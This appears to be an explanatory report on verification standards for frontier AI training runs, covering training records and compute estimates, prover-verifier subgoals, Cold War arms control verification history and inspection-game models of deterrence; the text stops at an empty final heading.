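# Minimum verification standards for frontier AI training runs

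## What a training run leaves behind and what can be checked

In verification of AI training, an outside party checks a developer's claims about how it built a model. Most of the interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governments have begun to write rules for these models, and some researchers want states to agree on common limits. A rule might cap the size of a training run, forbid certain data or require safety tests at set points, but it is of little use unless somebody can tell whether the developer followed it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, adds that checks should not reveal the developer's secrets or weaken the security of its systems, which makes the task much harder. Nobody can yet verify a large training run completely. How much checking is enough in the meantime depends on what a run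 consists of and what records it produces.

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Computers feed the model text in fragments called tokens, measure how badly it predicts the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a step, and the process repeats for weeks. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy the work. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP.

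### From chips to final weights

Few developers describe a large training run in detail. Reflection, which publishes its models' weights, did so for its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the first long stage and about 10,500 for a later one. Chips of this class can be traced before they are used because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce the fast memory they need. The buildings that house the chips can also be traced, through permits, cooling equipment and heavy power use. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. This is evidence of computing capacity, but it does not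 show what the chips computed.

Before training began, Reflection gathered web pages, computer code and scientific documents, removed duplicates and unwanted material, and stored the rest in files as training-ready tokens with provenance markers. Each checkpoint records how far through the files the run had got. Anyone with the files, the code and the checkpoints could in principle work out which text the model had seen by a given step.

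Pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 23.8 trillion tokens and lasted 21.9 days. The job broke down and recovered 103 times. About 77% of the elapsed time went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. The system saved a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. On-call staff recorded each failure and restart in a shared logbook, and software logged the model's internal statistics every ten steps. These records would give a verifier plenty of detail, but even an honest run has gaps and discarded stretches, and a dishonest developer could pass off other work as one of them.

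Reflection further trained the model for about four days on longer and more specialized material, then began post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training started with worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. It used about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training, so a verifier who watched only pre-training would have missed most of the chip time.

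This stage also leaves a different kind of evidence. The model generates much of its own training material as it goes, so no finished dataset exists in advance. For every chip that adjusted weights, between four and five others were producing attempts, the same kind of work as answering customers. Checkpoints of 14.5 terabytes, saved every two steps, pile up quickly, and a developer that wants them only for crash recovery can delete the old ones. Reflection also trained a second model for safety from the same pre-trained checkpoint and then taught the final model to imitate both, so the final weights derive from two separately trained models.

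Inspecting the final weights cannot replace inspecting the records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are inadequate for reliably verifying them to another party.

The code, data, settings and series of checkpoints together make up a run's training transcript. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published one for a model family built at the Allen Institute for AI, with every intermediate checkpoint, the training data, the code and the logs. The run branched at one stage, when the team trained four versions side by side with different settings before settling on a checkpoint. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can keep and release a full transcript, but it is a small model by frontier standards, and its makers wanted to publish everything, unlike a company with trade secrets.

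### Counting FLOP

The size of a run follows from the number of chips, their peak speed, the time they run, and the fraction of peak speed that training achieves, which engineers call utilization. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, going by the figures in *Neurograf v1* (2026), and Ettinger and colleagues reached a utilization of 41 to 43%. Take 10,000 such chips at 40%:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

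A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

Utilization varies a lot. Reflection averaged 18% during pre-training, and at that rate the same 10,000 chips would need about 640 days. A count of chips and days therefore gives only an upper limit on the size of a run.

A different estimate ignores the hardware. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, a parameter being in effect a weight, and an active one being a weight that the model uses for that token. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took roughly

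6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware method gives about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, using Reflection's figure of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, the 18% utilization, and the productive 77% of the 21.9 days. The two results differ by less than 10%. This agreement helps a verifier because a developer that falsifies one set of figures has to falsify the other to match.

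### Claims about compute, data and checkpoints

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the training and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims. A training run is declared if the prover has reported it and undeclared if not. The verifier's checks cover compute, data and checkpoints.

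A developer might claim that a training run used fewer than 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes two ways to estimate compute, from hardware and from parameters. European Union guidelines accept either type of estimate within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer applies the hardware method to each stage of training, multiplying peak speed by measured utilization and by chip-hours. A verifier can look up only the peak speed. The other figures come from the developer, so the verifier needs separate evidence of how many chips ran and for how long.

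For data, the prover might claim that it trained a model on a given list of datasets and that none of them contains prohibited biological sequences. The makers of the open model family *Apertus 1.5* (2026) publicly list all their training datasets, with versions and licenses, and anyone can download and audit them. Searching the listed datasets for forbidden material is fairly simple, but it is harder to show that the model was trained on nothing else. Baker and colleagues say their methods could support a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

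A claim about checkpoints ties the other two claims to the model itself. For example, the prover might claim to have produced one checkpoint from an earlier one by running the declared code on the declared data. In the scheme that *SciCheck* (2026) sets out, the prover first makes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that hides the checkpoints' contents but would expose any later change to them. The verifier then picks parts of the run at random, re-executes (repeats) each one from its saved starting point, and compares the outcome with the checkpoint to which the prover committed.

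### The four subgoals and complete verification

A verifier could confirm every claim it receives and still miss an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the task into four subgoals, two concerning what the prover has declared and two concerning what it may have left out.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover carried out its declared runs as claimed | A developer reports a smaller run than the real one |
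| 1.B | The declared runs have the properties that the rules require | A developer truthfully declares a forbidden dataset and hopes that nobody notices |
| 2.A | Known data centers host no undeclared large-scale use | Chips that supposedly serve customers train a model |
| 2.B | No hidden data center, or scattered collection of chips, is large enough for a violation | A state builds a cluster and never reports it |

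The scheme applies to large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues take to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. If all four statements are true at that scale, no large run can have broken the rules.

Beam shows why subgoal 2.A needs separate attention. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main jobs and ran lower-priority work on the other eight until they were needed as spares. At that ratio, a pre-training run on 6,144 chips takes up 96 racks and leaves 768 spare chips, and even a perfect record of the run would not show what those spares were doing.

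A regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheater can choose where to cheat. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center. A rational cheater would build the data center and get caught about one time in five, however good the checks on declared runs are. Baker and colleagues add that a prover could combine small violations under several subgoals into one large one, so they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the overall threshold to leave a margin.

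Verification is complete when all four subgoals are met with certainty, so that the verifier confirms every declared run and no undeclared run can exist. A regime, meaning a set of rules and institutions, is partial if its verification falls short of this ideal. Any regime that states could set up today would be partial, and there are difficulties with all four subgoals.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and expect the layers that rely on chips and attached devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until research advances substantially. Current work supports that expectation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would fingerprint everything entering and leaving a data center, so that a prover could not smuggle out the results of undeclared work. They have specified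 the device but not built it, and it addresses only subgoals 1.A and 2.A.

Subgoal 1.B depends on tests of what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, says in its *Summary* of a longer paper on verification that these tests lag behind the models. On subgoal 2.B, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable as violations require less computing.

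Experts disagree about how soon better hardware could close these gaps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

### Companies and rival states

These weaknesses matter less when a government checks its own companies than when rival states check each other, because a government has legal power over companies on its territory. MIRI observes that domestic companies also tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws, which would make some of the tools designed for treaties excessive at home. Ordinary inspection can achieve a lot in this setting. Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, as technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks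 different from America’s*. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, has proposed going further, with independent evaluators who would work inside a laboratory during training and have the same access as an employee. As of September 2026, this proposal had not become American law.

Between rival states, the prover may be a government. It can hide a data center, tamper with chips before inspectors see them and pressure staff who might talk. It also has reason to fear the verifier, since an inspector who can read a model's weights can steal them, and even a data center's location and capacity may be strategically sensitive. Verification methods must therefore withstand a state's resources while revealing very little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the confidentiality features in current chips would hold against every state, and it mentions neutral data centers,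 which the parties would build and guard jointly, as one alternative. Proof of a violation would still leave open whether the government was to blame, because a company may have acted without its backing.

Relations between the United States and China are at an early stage by this measure. The two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. The mechanism would let each government warn the other but would not give either a right to inspect.

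## How arms control treaties settled how much checking was enough

The United States and the Soviet Union faced much the same difficulty during the Cold War. They bargained for decades over the right to inspect each other and signed several treaties that neither could verify completely. Their records show how both technical evidence and political bargaining shaped the standard of proof.

### Three inspections or seven

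In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because seismic stations, which record tremors, could not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

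American documents largely bear this out, though the bargaining had some technical basis. In February 1963 William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told CIA director John McCone to expect 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union. According to McCone's record of the meeting, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), intelligence might explain up to half of them, which would leave 20 to 25. Seven visits would then cover about 30% of the suspicious events, and three visits about 13%. Seismologists could not tell either government which share was enough, although they could supply the estimates.

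The American figure also kept falling, as Allan Krass recounts in *Verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified event, then a fraction of them, then 20 a year, and eventually seven, with a secret fallback of six. Improvements in seismology may explain some of the decline. American officials insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while Soviet officials called it a political one. A growing number of American experts thought that even three inspections would be enough to deter cheating.

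Foster based his case on what a cheater could gain. He expected the system to miss explosions of up to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) in granite, and of up to 10 or 20 kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. His staff believed the Soviet Union could probably hide one test, or perhaps a few, but not a series long enough to matter. McCone still worried that the treaty would halt American weapons development without guaranteeing that Soviet development would stop too.

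The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage by inspectors on their way to a site. He conceded that he had no ready answer if a suspicious tremor occurred near a sensitive military installation, which he acknowledged might happen.

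Agreement on the number of inspections would not have settled everything. In a joint letter of April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described a deadlock over what to negotiate first (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota before working out the procedures, and the Western governments wanted the reverse. Krass concludes that the two sides were much further apart than their proposals of three and seven inspections suggest.

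The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on July 15, 1963. The American and British envoys replied that they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The three governments signed it three weeks later, in August. They had limited the treaty to what they could verify with checks they all accepted, so underground testing continued. That month, American agencies began preparing underground tests of higher yield.

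### From adequate to effective verification

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s produced limits on long-range nuclear weapons that each side could check from outside, with satellites, radars and listening posts. Negotiators chose what to limit partly for ease of checking, and the limits applied to launchers, such as missile silos, rather than to the missiles themselves. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, called that difference very important for monitoring. Satellites can spot a new silo far more easily than a missile stored indoors.

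The American standard in this period was "adequate" verification. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by two scholars for a mock Senate hearing, defines adequacy as the level that "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation." On this view, a verifier needs to protect the benefits of the treaty but doesn't need to catch every technical breach, and it can act on reasonable suspicion without proof that would satisfy a court.

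The two scholars backed the definition with a calculation. A secret weapons program would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment undetected. Even if American intelligence had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The program would also take at least ten years, which left time to react. But the 6% figure holds only if the four chances are independent, and a state that knew how to hide one stage might well know how to hide the next.

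Critics thought the standard of "adequate" verification was too lax. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that undetected violations would be too small to matter, and cited a new Soviet missile, the SS-25, as a serious breach of SALT II. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, which was stricter and relied more on inspections inside the other country.

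The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007), it was the first US treaty to allow American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's soil. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, explained the verification standard in an address on December 15, 1987. He said verification should show, in time for the United States to respond, whether the other side had exceeded the limits in any "militarily significant way" (address included in the declassified CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, 1988).

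Nitze admitted that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same freedom at home. He argued that a few hidden missiles would be of little use because the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without being seen. The issue had practical importance because Pentagon officials disagreed about how many of the missiles the Soviet Union had, according to a newspaper report of February 1988.

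Nitze's test is close to the Mershon Center's definition of adequacy. Both depend on how significant a violation is and when it is detected, so the change from "adequate" to "effective" had more to do with access than with the underlying idea. Two years before the treaty, Krass also concluded that a workable standard must rest on being able to detect militarily significant violations.

How much access the standard required depended on whether a treaty banned weapons or capped their number. In the later talks on long-range weapons, Nitze wanted inspections of suspect sites and closer monitoring of factories because that treaty would set a cap. A single missile proves a violation of a ban, but inspectors have to know the total to check a cap. A limit on the size of training runs would be a cap, since chips and smaller runs would remain legal.

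Nitze's test also required a response to violations, not just timely detection. The INF inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty open to violation. The United States raised concerns about a new Russian missile in meetings from 2013 onward. Russia denied any breach, but *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) says it had reportedly begun to deploy the missile by 2018. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is deeply skeptical of arms control, contends that American governments are usually reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process. In this case the United States did act, withdrawing from the treaty in August 2019, about six years after it first raised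 its concerns.

### The IAEA's numbers

Nitze never said how many hidden missiles would be significant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and it defines its standard in numbers. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

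| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary factories, has tested its methods and has made the other parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

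The inspection goal for a plant has two components, quantity and timeliness. Inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, and they must visit often enough to rule out an abrupt removal during the year. How often they must visit depends partly on the material's conversion time. A yearly visit might be enough for low-enriched uranium, but it would come far too late for plutonium metal.

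The agency then sets performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Some targets are quite low. In one IAEA example, inspectors checking fresh fuel count the items and test them with a 50% chance of finding gross defects.

The weights and times come from physics and engineering, but the required probability is a choice. No measurement shows that a 50% chance is enough, so the IAEA's percentage still rests on the same kind of political judgment as in 1963. Stating that judgment as a number lets inspectors plan their work around it, and anyone who wants a stricter standard has to say how much stricter and pay for the additional inspections.

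### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing body to verify it. Its members promise to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arises. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended this arrangement in 1976, in a passage that Krass quotes. It acknowledged that the ban was difficult to verify, especially in closed societies, but thought biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not change the military balance. This is the test of military significance again, used here to justify almost no checking.

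That judgment did not last. A few years later, Vice President George Bush pointed to reports of violations and blamed their persistence partly on the treaty's lack of effective verification. American officials now saw the risk differently, although the convention's text had not changed. Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification protocol. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

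Weak verification can therefore be reasonable when cheating brings little advantage. Frontier AI fits that condition poorly, because the states that would sign an agreement expect the technology to be very important.

### Secrets, factories and politics

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify monitoring as the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. When no level of access satisfies both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the two world wars and in the Cold War. Nitze's refusal to accept inspections anywhere and at any time fits their argument well, since the United States had secrets to protect.

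Technology affects how much access a verifier needs. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares modern weapons technologies on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, a verifier has to look more closely. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and the armed forces. When it is high, a close inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the treaty. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspecting the factory around it may reveal many trade secrets.

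An AI data center falls somewhere between the two. A large one is easy to find, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. The same building may also serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

According to Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification concludes that domestic politics can change the standard even when technology and access stay the same. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Her evidence includes the dispute over "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles an underground test by setting it off in a large cavern. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters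 stressed the difficulties and the risk of being caught.

SALT is perhaps a cleaner test of her claim, because US administrations reached different verdicts on nearly the same evidence. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements. Such disputes were especially damaging because American law requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a determined minority can block one by arguing that it is unverifiable.

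### Daley's feedback argument

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems reinforce one another in AI. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires deeper access, which increases the fear of espionage.

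AI could speed up this cycle. Software that finds a forbidden training run can also use seemingly harmless compliance data to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. States must also consider what better systems might later extract from data a rival has stored. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor could make agreement harder to reach.

During the Cold War, missiles on test flights broadcast performance data, known as telemetry, which the other side could intercept. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's SIPRI book, explains that this data helped analysts measure a missile's payload capacity, which SALT II limited, and estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union learned through espionage how much American satellites could intercept, and began encrypting the signals. American senators then cited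 the encryption, along with the loss of listening posts in Iran, as evidence that important limits could not be verified. President Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty's rule on encryption.

Satellite photography also served both verification and military planning, but its history was different. The Soviet Union at first called it illegal, then quietly dropped the objection in 1963. Krass attributes the change to Soviet leaders wanting such pictures themselves. It also helped that satellites were hard to thwart. Encrypting a signal was simple, but to counter a satellite a state had to attack it or rely on mobile weapons and elaborate, often unreliable camouflage. Better monitoring made agreement easier in this case, and the SALT treaties depended on it. The two sides had also moved closer on the number of test-ban inspections over several years, from 20 against none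 to seven against three, before the talks failed.

Daley's cycle therefore seems most likely where the monitored state can cut off the information and gains little from the monitoring method. For AI, these conditions fit detailed checks inside a data center better than overhead searches for large sites.

Technology might also weaken the link between access and espionage. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would combine special-purpose hardware in data centers with a jointly verified facility that runs checks without exposing the underlying data. Daley wants something similar, which he calls filterability, where channels carry only the compliance claim and the inspected state can audit them. He regards it as conjecture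 that such channels would withstand a hostile state. However, he does not estimate how strong each link in the cycle is. If each round of doubt produces a smaller demand than the last, the two sides could still settle on a level of access that both can accept.

Politics may matter more than the cycle. The Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before verification design matters, and Daley assumes that they are. The American envoy in Moscow in 1963 thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China. The New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's new book, which argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Such a change could allow inspections that years of technical work had not made possible.

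### How training differs from missiles and plutonium

Nitze could tolerate a few hidden missiles because they were useless without flight tests, crews and bases. A trained model needs much less support. One of Beam's full checkpoints, at 7.7 terabytes, fits on a single large hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy has been destroyed. The owner would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale, so some of Nitze's reasoning still applies. But as Daley points out, if a verifier discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

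The time available is also much shorter. The Mershon Center's scholars could count on ten years between the start of a weapons program and deployment, while Beam's main training stages took about eight weeks. A process like the INF dispute, with years of meetings before any response, would be too slow.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could also rely on physical signals. They used neutron detectors to tell apart two Soviet missiles, one banned and one legal, that had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A model's weights give off no comparable signal about what the model will do. Computing power does leave traces, but better training methods let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will always be enough for the same bomb.

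The strategic setting for AI also differs from that of nuclear arms control. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A government that believes a lead in AI would be permanent has little reason to accept any limit, however good the verification.

The historical record is limited to a handful of major agreements, most of them between the same two countries, and governments signed them after choosing terms they could check. It cannot show what probability of detection would deter a cheater in AI, or whether a standard that worked for missiles would be enough for training runs.

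### Joint testing before agreement

The test-ban talks also set a more encouraging precedent by having scientists study how to monitor a ban. Moscow announced a halt to its own tests in the spring of 1958. Before deciding whether to follow, the American and British leaders agreed with Khrushchev to sponsor a conference of scientists in Geneva on monitoring, according to the National Security Archive. Five years later the three governments still could not agree on underground tests, so joint scientific study was plainly not enough.

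In a later and much longer effort, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions while a comprehensive ban remained out of reach. When the politics changed, negotiators had tested methods to draw on, and they built the group's ideas into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley treats this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. But one success does not show that the testing caused the agreement, and the group could rely on arms control institutions that AI does not have.

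Daley also doubts that AI can wait twenty years. He proposes short cycles of testing that could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises involving chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and independent scientists. The tests would measure what a proposed system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what information it leaks, before governments commit to positions that are hard to abandon.

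## How probability, scale and delay set a minimum standard

Joint trials could show what a verification system detects, but governments would still have to decide whether that is enough. Their decision depends on four quantities: the smallest violation that matters, the chance of detecting it, the delay before detection, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often a test reports a violation when there is none. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the mathematics of the problem to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of it. The mathematics cannot determine how much risk a government should accept, but it shows how changing one quantity affects what the others have to be.

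### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a country that cheats without being noticed gains G. If the verifier catches it, the country forfeits that gain and also suffers a loss L, such as sanctions or the end of an agreement it valued. Honest behavior brings neither gain nor loss. If the verifier detects cheating with probability p, the cheater can expect

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating fails to pay when this is less than zero, which happens when

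p > G ÷ (G + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control treaties. If the gain is four times the loss, G = 4L, the verifier needs a detection probability above 4L ÷ 5L, or 80%. If the gain is a quarter of the loss, the threshold falls to 20%. Ticket inspectors can check few passengers because a fare dodger saves a small fare and risks a large fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 removes the incentive to cheat.

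The condition assumes that a developer who is caught loses the gain. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a basic inspection game in which the offender pays a penalty but keeps the proceeds, so the required probability becomes G ÷ L. With G = 4L that would be 400%, so no amount of inspection would deter the offender. A verifier that discovers a half-finished training run may be able to stop it and deny the developer most of the benefit. If it discovers the run after the developer has copied the finished model, it can only punish. The 80% figure therefore applies only to detection early enough to take the gain away.

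Better proof of cheating can partly make up for fewer inspections. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi design a cryptographic protocol that gives a party that catches a cheater a certificate anyone can check and nobody can forge against an innocent party. They expect public exposure to hurt a cheater far more than exposure to a single partner. If public exposure made the loss in the example above four times as large, L would equal G and the required probability would fall from 80% to 50%.

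A low chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development when one is six months ahead. In the main example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheater gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Gan chose these values for illustration.

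At that threshold, however, about 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed, so the standard gives poor protection against a rival who isn't deterred. Deterrence works only if the rival calculates correctly and values the outcomes as the verifier supposes. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would agree to pay for.

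### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers use a similar idea to decide how much security a protocol needs. They traditionally assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, or that participants may do anything. Protocols designed for the first case offer weak security, but designing for the second makes them inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses and governments.

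Some protocols guarantee a minimum chance of catching cheating, called the deterrence factor, rather than making cheating impossible. In one such protocol, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check that they were prepared correctly. The designer can choose the deterrence factor by changing the number of copies and the number of parts into which each private input is split. Three of each give 50%, and ten of each give about 90%.

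Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, applied the idea to AI computing in a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya argues that a verifier doesn't have to make every hidden computation physically impossible. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one has to stay hidden every time. The verifier can therefore add random checks and independent layers of monitoring until the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain.

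Modest chances of detection combine into a high one if they are independent. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A covert training run that needed 100 separate evasions, each with a 2% chance of exposure, would go undetected only about 13% of the time.

But the risks of being caught on each attempt may not be independent. Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker can build a replica of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret. A trick that has worked 100 times on the replica will probably work on the real equipment too, in which case repeating it adds little risk of being caught. Cankaya replies that the attacker would have to defeat every layer at once, using a flaw that open testing had failed to find. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe have different strengths and weaknesses, so they are less likely to share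 a single flaw. The case for covert security is strongest where the verifier draws fresh random samples, because practice does not help an attacker predict them.

### When no penalty is large enough

As the gain grows relative to the loss, the required detection probability approaches 100%, reaching 99% at G = 99L. A state might believe that one successful training run would put it permanently ahead of its rivals, after which no sanction could hurt it. Only near-certain detection, early enough to stop the run, would deter such a state. It does not fit the description of a covert adversary, because it needs to stay hidden only until the run succeeds.

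Gan finds a similar limit when both countries have paused at the same level, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead is enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring will deter cheating. If winning takes the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, an agreement can hold for about a year under the assumptions of the main example.

A penalty that governments would not carry out adds nothing to the loss, L, however severe it looks in a treaty. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart a race that is likely to destroy both sides. Its threat to resume development is therefore not credible, and monitoring cannot deter cheating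 until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

One way around the problem is to reduce the gain from defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much they would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. If verification works almost in real time, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive before its rivals react.

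*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and disputes that there is much to gain. It argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating and that rational states that understood this would probably need little enforcement. If so, G could be close to zero or negative, and modest checks would be enough to reassure both sides. Inspections cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what governments believe a secret model would do for them. A verifier that is unsure should plan for the larger gain, since underestimating it could leave the agreement too weak to deter violations.

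### How many checks are enough

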